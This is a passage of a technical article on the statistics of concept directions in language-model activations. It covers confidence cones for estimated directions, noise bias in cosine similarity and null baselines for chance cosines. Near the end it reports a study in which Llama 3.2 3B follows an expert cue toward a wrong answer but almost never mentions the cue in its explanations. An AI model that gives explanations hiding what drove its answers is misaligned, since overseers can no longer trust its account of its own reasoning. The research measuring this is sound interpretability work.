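R̄² is the average of all the dot products between the unit vectors. Like ‖v‖², it is too high because it includes each vector's product with itself. Each of these products equals 1, and together they contribute 1/n to the average. In pure noise, the other products average zero, so ten pairs give an R̄ of about 0.32. With 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, R̄ would almost always be between 0.31 and 0.33, so getting a similar R̄ from different samples is not evidence of a signal.

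Researchers commonly estimate κ with an approximation by Banerjee and colleagues:

κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²)/(1 − R̄²)

With R̄ = 0.32 and d = 4,096, this approximation gives about 1,440, above the true value of 1,360 for a concept with τ² = 10. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *vMFER*, use it to measure disagreement between gradients in reinforcement learning. They warn that the estimate becomes very large in high dimensions, and apply the approximation to gradients with respect to an agent's action instead of its many network weights.

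The correction follows from the same average. If the true mean of the unit vectors has length A, products between distinct vectors average A², so

expected R̄² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)A²

Solving for A² gives

estimated A² = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1)

This is the mean cosine between distinct pair differences, and is the unit-length equivalent of M from the earlier correction. If it is zero or negative, the data give no evidence of a preferred direction. Otherwise, its square root should replace R̄ in the formulas for κ and the cone. For ten pairs in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the typical results are:

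| | Pure noise | τ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| R̄ | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| κ without correction | 1,440 | 2,130 |
| Cone half-angle without correction | 44° | 34° |
| Estimated A² | 0 | 0.09 |
| κ with correction | 0 | 1,360 |
| Cone half-angle with correction | none | 45.5° |

Without the correction, pure noise gives a cone of about 45 degrees at any sample size. The bootstrap has a similar flaw for the same reason.

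In simulations by Fischer and colleagues, estimates of κ from 100 vectors in 20 dimensions averaged 2.23 when the true value was 1. All three of their estimators, including maximum likelihood, had this upward bias. Substituting the expected R̄² into the approximation gives about 2.26. In three dimensions, the bias was only about 0.04.

### Regions that can include every direction

A more cautious confidence region contains every candidate direction that a test does not reject. Paindaveine and Verdebout give a test suited to high dimensions. The researcher removes the part of each unit vector that lies along the candidate direction, rescales the remainders to length 1 and applies the Rayleigh test to them. If the candidate is correct, the remainders should have no preferred direction.

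The approximate shape of the region is easy to derive, although checking every direction in 4,096 dimensions is impossible. With ten pairs and τ² = 10, the region is a cone around m̂ with a half-angle of about 46 degrees, close to the corrected cone. With pure noise, the region includes every direction in about 95% of samples, which is correct because noise gives no reason to prefer one direction to another. The researcher can also test a single candidate, such as a published sycophancy direction, without computing the whole region.

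Weak signals can also cause problems for confidence regions in three dimensions. *Inference on the mode of weak directional signals* (2015) compares two confidence regions for the main arrival direction of 148 cosmic rays. The arrival directions clustered significantly but moderately around one direction. The region from the Wald test was much larger than the one from the Watson test, which remains accurate even when the directions are almost evenly spread.

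### The floor of directional agreement

The same bias affects Braun's directional agreement, the mean cosine between the pair differences and their own average. When that average is taken over unit vectors, the measure equals R̄, because the mean of uᵢ·m̂ is ū·m̂. Braun averages the unnormalized differences instead, but this changes little when their lengths are similar, so the measure has the same floor of about 1/√n.

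Leaving out each pair in turn removes the floor, but the result is then too low, because the average of the other pairs is itself a noisy estimate. Taking the square root of the mean cosine between distinct pairs avoids both problems, apart from sampling noise. For a τ² of 10, it gives about 0.30 at any sample size, while the other measures depend on n:

| Pairs | Agreement in pure noise | Agreement at τ² = 10 | Same, leaving each pair out |
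|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Ten pairs of pure noise would thus score slightly higher than 250 pairs that share a real direction, so uncorrected scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

The floor does not explain the main result of Braun and colleagues, that behaviours with higher agreement are easier to steer. They used 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours, so the floor was about 0.06 for all of them. High agreement predicted a larger average effect and fewer questions on which steering backfired. They report that steering backfired on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset. They also plotted the cosines between distinct pair differences, which have no floor.

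### What unit length discards

Dividing each pair difference by its length gives every pair the same weight, which helps when a few pairs are extremely noisy. Suppose nine of ten pairs have the usual τ² of 10 and the noise in the tenth is ten times as long. The ordinary mean difference would be about 73 degrees from the true direction, but the mean of the unit vectors would be about 48 degrees from it. Paindaveine and Verdebout add that, in high dimension, methods based on unit vectors lose almost no precision even when there are no outliers, provided the data meet their symmetry assumptions.

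Equal weighting can also make the estimate worse. A pair difference may be short because the two texts barely differ in the concept, and its direction is then mostly noise. Scaling it up to length 1 gives that noisy pair as much influence as a clear one.

Length may also be related to how steerable a behaviour is. In Braun's data, the more steerable behaviours had longer pair differences on average. Bas and Novak found no such relation, but they used a different model and scored open-ended responses. Both comparisons are between whole behaviours, so they don't show whether longer differences should get more weight within a set of pairs.

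### Unequal spread

The von Mises–Fisher distribution assumes that directions scatter equally in every dimension perpendicular to the mean. In high dimensions, it is practically the same as the earlier model of pair differences, which assumes equal noise in every dimension. *Statistical analysis on high-dimensional spheres and shape spaces* describes it as a normal distribution with the same variance in every dimension, restricted to vectors of length 1. Real activations, however, have far more noise in some dimensions than in others.

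The answer letters again provide an example. Suppose that τ² is 10 and half the noise variance comes from the difference between A and B, while the rest spreads over thousands of dimensions. With ten pairs, the error depends on how often A is the sycophantic answer:

| Split between A and B | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 35° |
| 6–4 | 40° |
| 7–3 | 49° |
| 10–0 | 67° |

If a coin flip decides which letter marks the sycophantic answer, a 45.5-degree cone contains the true direction only 66% of the time, even with the correct κ. The cone also doesn't show that much of the error lies along one known axis. The researcher could remove that error by balancing the letters.

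Geologists face the same problem. According to the documentation of PmagPy, a software package for palaeomagnetism, Fisher's cone is probably inappropriate when directions scatter in an ellipse. The documentation recommends the Kent distribution, which adds a parameter for how elongated the ellipse is. The more general Fisher–Bingham distribution allows a different spread along every axis, but in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million parameters, while ten pair differences contain only 40,960 numbers. Its normalising constant is also hard to compute, and Fischer and colleagues cite one method that works only up to seven dimensions.

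A researcher could fit one of these distributions after reducing the activations to a few dimensions, preferably chosen with other data. The region would cover only the error within those dimensions. Beran's bootstrap cone needs no model of the spread, but it has the bias described earlier. To adapt the candidate test to unequal noise, the researcher can replace the chi-square threshold with one obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the remainders and recomputing the statistic each time. This requires only that any noise vector is as likely as its opposite.

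The assumption that samples are independent can fail, as can the assumption of equal spread. Mardia quotes the statistician C. R. Rao's comment that Fisher treated lava samples from the same area as independent, although nearby samples may be correlated. Contrast pairs from the same template may also be correlated.

### Use in language-model research

As of December 2026, no published study of language models appears to put a von Mises–Fisher confidence cone around a concept direction. Some machine-learning papers instead use the distribution to draw cones around data. In *MARGIN* (2026), a method for detecting vulnerabilities, each cone covers a chosen share of the examples in a class, so it doesn't shrink as examples accumulate. At a τ² of 10, a cone containing 95% of pair differences would have a half-angle of about 74 degrees, compared with less than 6 degrees for the confidence cone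 from 1,000 pairs.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) is the closest work on concept directions. Nguyen and Leng model pair differences with the von Mises–Fisher distribution and use the mean direction as the concept direction, but they do not estimate κ or a confidence region. In Llama 2 models, their directions for truthfulness and utility were very similar to the ordinary mean difference, especially in the middle and later layers, even with six examples. This similarity is weak evidence that either direction is accurate. If the lengths of the pair differences vary by 20%, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 even on pure noise, because both methods average the same vectors with slightly different weights.

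Nguyen and Leng also tested how well their truthfulness direction identifies correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. Across three Llama 2 Chat models, it averaged 62.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for a principal component. They report a standard error of 0.0 over 15 trials for their method. But every trial used the same six examples and changed only the order of the answer choices, which does not affect their direction. The standard error therefore does not measure how much the accuracy would change with six different examples.

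## Comparing two estimated directions

Many papers cite the cosine similarity between two estimated directions as evidence that a model represents two concepts along the same direction or along separate ones. Independent sampling errors in the two estimates bias this cosine towards zero, so related concepts look more distinct than they are. If the estimates share examples, the sampling error they have in common usually biases the cosine upwards, making unrelated concepts look alike.

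### Noise makes related concepts look distinct

Let ρ be the cosine between the true directions of concepts A and B, and suppose that a researcher estimates each direction from its own examples. As with two estimates of one concept, noise barely changes the dot product but makes both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine:

cos(v_A, v_B) ≈ ρ·√(r_A·r_B)

Here r_A is the value of 1/(1 + τ²/n) for concept A, and r_B is the value for concept B. r_A is the expected cosine between v_A and a second estimate of the same concept from the same number of new examples, and r_B is the equivalent for concept B.

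In Scherbakov's data, two estimates of the same concept direction, each made from eight stories per side, had a cosine (r) of about 0.43. If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.9 (26 degrees) and r is 0.43 for both, the observed cosine is 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.39 (67 degrees). A researcher could easily conclude that the concepts are mostly distinct, although even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only 0.43.

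Unequal noise can also change which concepts look most alike. Suppose sycophancy has a true cosine of 0.5 with optimism and 0.7 with deference. If r is 0.95 for sycophancy and optimism but 0.3 for deference, the observed cosines are 0.48 and 0.37, so optimism wrongly appears closer to sycophancy. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports a similar problem when comparing representations across modalities, where differences in reliability changed the ranking of language models.

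### Correcting for noise

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true cosine:

ρ ≈ cos(v_A, v_B) / √(r_A·r_B)

Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904. Each r must measure the agreement between directions estimated from the same number of examples as the directions in the numerator. If the researcher compares directions from the full datasets but measures agreement between halves, they must first convert each half-sample agreement h to r = 2h/(1 + h). Suppose h is 0.43 for both concepts, so r is 0.60. A true cosine of 0.9 would appear as 0.54. Dividing by 0.60 recovers 0.9, but dividing by 0.43 gives 1.26, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

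Splitting the data is not strictly necessary. M, the average dot product between distinct pair differences, gives r as M/‖v‖². The correction therefore simplifies to

ρ ≈ v_A·v_B / √(M_A·M_B)

The half-to-full formula applies to a mean direction because doubling the number of independent examples halves the squared length of the noise, whatever the noise's shape. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* proves that the formula understates the benefit of averaging when the noise is not proportional to the signal, but that result is for linear CKA, which compares whole sets of activations and depends on squared covariances.

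Dependent examples are a bigger problem. In the earlier example with 200 pairs from five templates, directions from random halves had a cosine of 0.98, but directions from new templates had a cosine of only 0.49. If two concepts with a true cosine of 0.9 each had five templates of their own, the observed cosine would be about 0.44. A correction based on random halves would barely change that value, and the researcher would confidently report two distinct concepts. For the correction to account for template dependence, the halves need to contain different templates.

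*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* provides data for trying the correction. It covers eight concepts in three models that generate both text and images. Each text pair fills a fixed template, and each image pair consists of two edits of the same picture. Split-half cosines were at least 0.91 except for the image vectors for emotion and for left versus right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

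A half-sample agreement of 0.91 corresponds to an r of at least 0.95, so noise hardly affects most of the comparisons. In UniAR, the third model, the text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.60 for colour and 0.47 for emotion in the middle layers, which the correction raises to at most 0.63 and 0.49. In the noisiest case, the emotion vectors in Emu3.5, the correction raises the cosine only from 0.09 to about 0.12 if the image vector's split-half cosine was 0.45.

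Sampling error therefore doesn't explain why the text and image directions differ. The choice of examples still might, because every text pair for a concept ends in the same two words and the researchers used only the last token's activation for text. For images, they averaged over all tokens. Sampling error may matter more for steering. In Emu3.5's middle layers, the emotion vector from text steered images 1.18 times as well as the one from images, despite the low cosine between them. The researchers attribute such results mostly to weak image vectors, which fits the low split-half agreement.

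### When reliability is low

The correction divides by an estimate, so it becomes unstable when that estimate is close to zero. Suppose ten pairs have a τ² of 190, which gives an r of 0.05, and the effective dimension is 1,000. The standard error of M is then about 94% of its true value, and M is negative about 14% of the time. With two such concepts, at least one M would be negative in about a quarter of studies, so the corrected cosine would be undefined. In many others, M would be so small that the corrected cosine would be far above 1.

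Said and colleagues encountered both problems when they compared sentiment directions from native texts with those from translations. In Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, the direction from human translations had a split-half agreement of 0.009 in the smallest Gemma 4 model. Its cosine with the native direction was 0.143, above the formula's maximum of 0.091, so the corrected value would be about 1.6. In the next model up, the split-half agreement was −0.053 and the correction was undefined.

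Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, analyse this instability for correlations. They compared two scores of how difficult images are for a classifier, within each of 100 image classes. Spearman's correction gave correlations above 1 in magnitude for 70 classes, the largest about 24,000. They prove that the corrected value has an infinite mean squared error because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. M can also be arbitrarily close to zero, so the argument should carry over to cosines.

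Truncating impossible values doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with 50 items, a reliability of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the truncated correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds, which gives a smaller correction. With 500 items, this reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 or fewer items and low reliability, their method made no correction in most runs. For concept directions, a researcher could likewise report only the raw cosine unless both values of M are clearly above zero.

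### Using a ceiling instead of a correction

Predicting the observed cosine under a particular hypothesis is more stable. If the two directions are the same, ρ is 1 and the expected cosine is at its ceiling, √(r_A·r_B), which can be calculated without dividing by a small number.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, use the same reasoning for a different measure. They put irrelevant text before test questions and found that the resulting changes in accuracy on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between models. To check whether noise could explain this, they measured how well each model's changes agreed between halves of the trials and scaled that reliability to the full sample. On one benchmark, this reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as 0.22 or more. The observed average was 0.00, so noise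 did not explain the lack of correlation.

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply a ceiling to concept directions. They gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's diabetes risk was high or low. The prompt also stated the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm. For missed cases, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation at a cost ratio of 2:1 from the mean at 20:1. They computed another for false alarms from the reverse ratios. A model that uses costs correctly should respond to these two increases in opposite ways, while one that reacts only to the larger number should respond to both in the same way.

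To estimate the ceiling, Liu's team computed each direction separately in two halves of the patients. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the missed-case and false-alarm directions was close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. A component common to both directions made up 68 to 94% of the response, though even two perpendicular directions would share 50%. But a cosine of 0.8 is very far from the −1 expected of opposite responses, and noise could not plausibly account for the difference.

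The evidence that the directions diverge in later layers is less general. The halves contained different patients but the same cost sentence, so the ceiling does not include variation between wordings. Wording strongly affected the models' answers. Only the two larger models responded correctly to both costs, and they did so with the original wording but neither of two paraphrases. A ceiling based on several paraphrases would probably be lower, which might explain some of the drop to 0.8.

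### Shared examples make unrelated concepts look alike

Researchers often compare several concepts with the same set of neutral texts. Suppose that they have n angry texts, n happy texts and n neutral texts, and that the activations contain only noise with total variance S. The noise in each of the three means has an expected squared length of S/n. Both directions subtract the same neutral mean, so its noise adds S/n to their dot product, while the other terms average zero. Each direction has a squared length of about 2S/n. The cosine is therefore

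(S/n) / (2S/n) = 0.5

In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations above what independent noise would give on average. Using k times as many neutral texts as angry or happy ones lowers the cosine to 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.09 when k is 10.

When there is also a signal, and both directions have the same length and reliability r, the expected cosine is ρr + (1 − r)/2. Noise then pulls the cosine towards 0.5 instead of zero. With r = 0.43, the results are:

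| True cosine | Observed, separate neutral texts | Observed, same neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Spearman's correction assumes independent errors and makes this bias worse. Dividing by 0.43 would turn the 0.29 for two perpendicular concepts into 0.66. The researcher can avoid this by using different neutral texts for each direction, or by estimating the squared length of the neutral mean's noise and subtracting it from v_A·v_B before applying the correction. The estimate is the total variance across the neutral texts divided by the number of texts.

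More data would remove the noise, but the true cosine would still depend on the choice of reference. If the true means of angry, happy and neutral texts are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from neutral to angry and from neutral to happy then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 even though the angry mean is no closer to the happy mean than to the neutral one.

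Texts that share content can have the same effect even if they aren't identical. Said's team translated the native Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting directions with the native ones. The cosine exceeded the ceiling in all 15 comparisons, for example 0.89 against 0.81 for Hausa in the smallest Gemma 4 model. The translated messages retain the originals' peculiarities, so the two directions share much of their noise.

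The shared noise can also have opposite signs. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared truth directions from affirmative and negated statements of the same facts in a small Qwen model and found a cosine of −0.415. An affirmative pair might be "The Sun is a star" minus "The Sun is a planet", and the matching negated pair would be "The Sun is not a planet" minus "The Sun is not a star". Any effect of the words "star" and "planet" themselves enters the two directions with opposite signs and lowers the cosine. But shared words do not fully explain the reversal, because the affirmative direction ranked a true negated statement above a false one with a probability of only 0.08 on facts that Vicidomini had left out when computing that direction.

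### Emotion directions and shared speakers

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured the effect of shared speakers on emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli used recordings of ten people speaking in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices, with 800 clips per emotion. Kuli estimated a direction for each emotion by subtracting the mean activation of the neutral clips from the mean activation of that emotion's clips. Kuli then repeated this with two separate groups of five speakers and compared directions across the groups.

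When estimated from separate speakers, two estimates of the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between angry and surprise. For happy, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. Sadness was clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion. The cosines between different emotions were about a third lower than when every direction used all ten speakers. Kuli concluded that roughly a third of the apparent similarity came from shared speaker identity.

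That estimate is probably too high, because the comparison also halved the number of speakers behind each direction. A self-agreement of 0.60 to 0.65 with five speakers corresponds to 0.75 to 0.79 with ten, so halving the sample would lower the cosines by 18 to 20% even if the speakers' effects were unrelated across emotions. By this calculation, sharing speakers accounts for only about a fifth of the original similarity, and the rest of the drop comes from the extra noise.

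Correcting for noise makes the remaining similarity look much stronger. The self-agreement and the cosines between emotions all come from groups of five speakers, so they need no rescaling. According to Kuli's figures, the self-agreement of surprise is between 0.61 and 0.65, which gives corrected cosines of about 0.92 to 0.98 with the angry and happy directions. These are far above the 0.5 expected if all emotions were equally far apart.

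Although Moshi's directions for the three emotions are nearly identical, a classifier at the same layer distinguished angry, happy and surprised clips from new speakers with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Even when the directions of two emotions have a cosine of 0.95, if both emotions are equally far from neutral, they are about a third of that distance from each other. But this difference was too small for precise steering. When Kuli added the angry or surprised direction, an emotion classifier rated the resulting speech as more happy than angry or surprised.

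### Subtracting a common mean

Researchers sometimes try to remove what several concepts share by subtracting the mean of all their directions. This creates negative cosines. After the subtraction, the K directions add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If they all have squared length L, then

0 = K·L + K(K − 1)·(average dot product)

The average cosine is therefore −1/(K − 1), whatever the original directions were. It is −1 for two concepts, −0.33 for four, −0.11 for ten and only −0.006 for the 171 emotions mentioned earlier. Moderately negative cosines in a study of few concepts are therefore no evidence that the concepts are opposites.

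Kuli removed the first principal component of the four emotion directions instead of their mean, and the cosine between angry and happy fell from 0.69 to −0.56. The component was strongly aligned with the angry, happy and surprised directions (0.89 to 0.94) but only weakly with sad (0.245). The remainders of the first three directions therefore had to sum to nearly zero, which requires an average cosine of about −0.44 between them. Most of the apparent opposition between anger and happiness comes from removing the component.

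### What "same" and "different" require

To claim that two directions differ, a researcher needs to show that their cosine is below the ceiling, √(r_A·r_B), by more than sampling error can explain. The ceiling should come from replicates that vary in whatever the claim generalises over, such as templates, writers or speakers. A low cosine alone is not enough, because it can also result from directions that are poorly reproducible. In Said's comparisons, the median cosine with the native direction was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations, but the human translations also gave less reproducible directions, which lowered their ceiling. The 95% interval for the shortfall from the ceiling excluded zero in 7 of the 15 comparisons with machine translations and in none of those with human translations.

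Using some of the same examples to estimate both directions usually raises the cosine between them, which makes a claim that they differ more conservative. The exceptions are when noise from the shared examples enters the two estimates with opposite signs and when a common mean is subtracted.

Showing that two directions are the same requires more precise estimates, since failing to find a difference may only reflect noise. With r = 0.43, the observed cosine would be 0.43 for identical directions and 0.30 for directions with a true cosine of 0.7. If the effective dimension is 50, the observed cosine varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample, so one comparison could not reliably distinguish the two cases. An r of 0.95 requires about 19τ² pairs for each concept, or 190 if τ² is 10. The two sets of examples must also be separate, and the interval for the corrected cosine should exclude values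 that would count as a meaningful difference.

If both directions use the same kind of reference, such as neutral speech, the researcher should also compare the two concepts directly. For anger and happiness, this means computing a direction from angry minus happy examples and checking whether its M is clearly above zero. This would show whether the model distinguishes the two emotions even when both differ from neutral in nearly the same way.

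## What cosine similarity to expect by chance

Unrelated concept directions can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.2, because a model's activations vary mostly along a small number of dimensions. This value can look like strong evidence that the concepts are related, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. To interpret a cosine, a researcher needs a null baseline suited to the specific claim, meaning the range of values that would occur without the claimed relation.

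### The isotropic baseline

The simplest baseline assumes that both vectors are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Scaling the vectors or rotating the space doesn't change the cosine, so we can give both vectors length 1 and make the first (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d entries sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096.

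*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the probability density of the cosine z between two random directions in d dimensions, which is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 768 dimensions, the distribution is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the paper treats cosines beyond ±0.108 (three standard deviations) as significant.

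*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) applies the same baseline to linear probes for different features in Llama 3.1 70B. In about 8,000 dimensions, 99.9% of random cosines fall within ±0.036, and the paper uses this range to conclude that the probes' weights are effectively uncorrelated. A narrow range is cautious here because it makes that conclusion harder to reach, although very noisy estimates of related directions could also fall inside it. A range that is too narrow is a problem when claiming that two directions are related, because almost any cosine then looks significant.

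### Effective dimension

The effective dimension introduced earlier, D = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), gives a more realistic spread. Let x and y be independent noise vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their dot product averages zero, and its square averages tr(Σ²). The squared length of each vector averages tr(Σ). If the lengths don't vary much, the variance of the cosine is therefore about

tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)² = 1/D

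The standard deviation of the cosine similarity expected by chance is 1/√D. Averaging n pair differences divides Σ by n, which leaves D unchanged, so the same standard deviation applies to concept directions that contain only noise.

At an effective dimension of 50, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.14. A cosine of 0.2 is then 1.4 standard deviations above zero and could easily occur by chance. Under the isotropic baseline, the same cosine would be 13 standard deviations above zero.

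A single dominant dimension can greatly reduce D. If one of 4,096 dimensions has as much variance as all the others combined, D is only 4. The approximation is poor at such low values because vectors with a large entry in the dominant dimension are also longer. It gives a spread of 0.5, while the correct value for normally distributed noise is about 0.34. In such cases, simulating the distribution is more reliable than counting standard deviations.

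D also averages over directions, and the spread of chance cosines can differ widely between them. For a fixed direction u of length 1, the variance of its cosine with a noise vector is about uᵀΣu/tr(Σ), the share of the total variance that lies along u. If u carries 10% of the variance, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.32, even if D is much larger than 10.

### Measurements in language models

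In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured cosines between the activations of randomly chosen tokens in four earlier language models, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one dimension out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of it. After they removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dimensions that dominated the cosines were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

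Subtracting the mean and equalising the variance solve different problems. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2022) point out that subtracting the mean brings the average cosine between random tokens to about zero, however unequal the variances are. Their measure estimates how many dimensions the data use, and its formula simplifies to tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²). Two dimensions with variances of 3 and 1 count as 1.6 dimensions, while variances of 75 and 1 give 1.03.

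Pair differences cancel a constant offset but keep the unequal variances of the entries. Standardising each entry makes the variances more equal but doesn't remove correlations between entries. It also changes the directions, so cosines computed before and after standardising are not comparable.

Newer studies measure the effective dimension directly, often calling it the "participation ratio". Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small and found that their effective dimension dropped to about ten in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports 17.9 for the activations of Qwen2.5 7B.

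In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers often add partly opposite vectors to the activation. They counted a cosine of −0.1 or lower between these vectors as a correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, −0.1 is six standard deviations below zero under the isotropic baseline, but only about three when they drew the vectors independently from each layer's real outputs. The second figure implies an effective dimension of about 900.

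| Vectors | Entries | Effective dimension | Isotropic spread | Spread from effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-sized models, middle layers | 768 | about 10 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2-sized models, last layer | 768 | 70 or more | 0.036 | 0.12 or less |
| Qwen2.5 7B activations | 3,584 | 17.9 | 0.017 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added by layers | 4,096 | about 900 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

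These figures depend as much on the method as on the model. For BGE-large, a model that represents texts as vectors, *The Price of Meaning* reports 158 dimensions from the participation ratio but 10.6 from the Levina–Bickel method, which uses only the variation among each point's close neighbours. The paper treats the lower figure as more relevant to its own topic, confusion between similar memories. The participation ratio, D, is the right measure for chance cosines because their variance is 1/D.

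*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values of the covariance above 0.01 and gets 57 to 63 for a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. This count doesn't give the spread of cosines, because it treats a dimension just above the threshold the same as a dominant one. The covariance also came from only 200 prompts, so at most 199 dimensions could have had any variance.

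Small samples also lower the estimated participation ratio. For normally distributed activations, n texts give an estimate of about 1/(1/D + 1/(n − 1)), where D is the true value. Ten pair differences with a true value of 50 would give about 7.6, and 200 texts with a true value of 4,096 would give about 190. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) found the same bias in the 4,096-dimensional layers of a language model. The usual estimate was much too low but still showed how dimensionality changed from layer to layer.

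A researcher can avoid most of this bias by measuring the spread directly. They compute the cosine between d₁ − d₂ and d₃ − d₄ for four different pair differences, repeat with other sets of four, and average the squared cosines to estimate 1/D. The subtractions cancel the true mean and double the covariance, but the doubling doesn't change D. This method also gives the effective dimension of the pair differences, which determines the error in a concept direction. Published figures usually describe whole activations instead, including the shared content that matching removes.

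The mean can distort any such comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts it before computing the participation ratio, because it would otherwise dominate the result. A shared mean can even make similar models look opposed. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the vectors that different models use to predict each word. One model's word similarities were negatively correlated with those of every other model until the analysis subtracted the average word vector, which raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

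### Stricter baselines

Better estimates of the spread still leave open what "chance" should mean. Each of the following baselines keeps some features of the real analysis and removes others:

| Baseline | Preserves | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | Number of dimensions | All structure in the activations | The result is unlikely for arbitrary vectors |
| Covariance-matched directions | How much activations vary in each direction | Labels and the fitting method | The result is unlikely for a typical direction in this model |
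| Shuffled labels | Texts and fitting method | Link between text and label, and the pairing | The labels matter, not just the method |
| Sign flips | Pairs, length of each difference, fitting method | Which text in each pair is positive | The pairs differ in a consistent direction |
| Unrelated concepts in the same format | Prompt format, fitting method, real concepts | The particular relation between two concepts | Two concepts are more alike than most |
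| Untrained networks | Architecture, texts, fitting method | Whatever the model learned | Training produced the result |

A covariance-matched direction is a random vector that varies as much along each dimension as the activations do. A simple way to draw one is to subtract the mean from a large set of activations, multiply each by an independent normal random number and add them up. The set must be large because ten pair differences, for example, span at most nine dimensions after mean subtraction, so random combinations of them would give far too wide a spread of cosine similarities. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering experiments, uses a cruder version that draws directions from the eight largest principal components. The cosine similarity between two such directions has a spread of at least 0.35 by chance.

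Shuffling labels means randomly reassigning "positive" and "negative" to the texts and recomputing the direction. If the texts come in matched pairs, shuffling breaks the pairs and restores the variation that matching had removed. In Scherbakov's stories, this would nearly quadruple the noise variance.

Sign flips keep the pairs intact: the researcher swaps the texts within randomly chosen pairs and recomputes the direction, as in the earlier check on the Rayleigh test. This preserves the unequal noise. However, flipped directions can still point partly along the original, which complicates steering tests. Flips also can't separate the concept from anything else that differs consistently within the pairs. If the sycophantic answer were always A, for example, a direction that represented only the answer letter would pass the test.

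If two directions share neutral texts, the researcher should shuffle the labels once and recompute both directions from the same relabelled texts, so that the baseline includes the noise they share.

### When a random direction is too easy to beat

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how the choice between covariance-matched and shuffled baselines can reverse a conclusion. Models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. With this cue, Llama 3.2 3B chose that answer 64 percentage points more often, but its explanations mentioned the cue only 0.4% of the time. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the model's internal representation of the cue still influenced the explanation.

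Eftekharizadeh fitted directions for the answer named in the cue. These directions accounted for about 95% of the variance in activation differences on new questions. Erasing the relevant direction from the activations changed the model's prediction for the start of its explanation by only 0.28% as much as naming a different answer in the cue did. This small change still exceeded the effect of covariance-matched random directions in all three repetitions.

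Next, Eftekharizadeh scrambled which answers the cues named and refitted the directions with the same method. The scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that this share be clearly below 50%, so the result failed this test. The scrambled directions removed about as much of the activation as the real ones, so edit size doesn't explain the failure.

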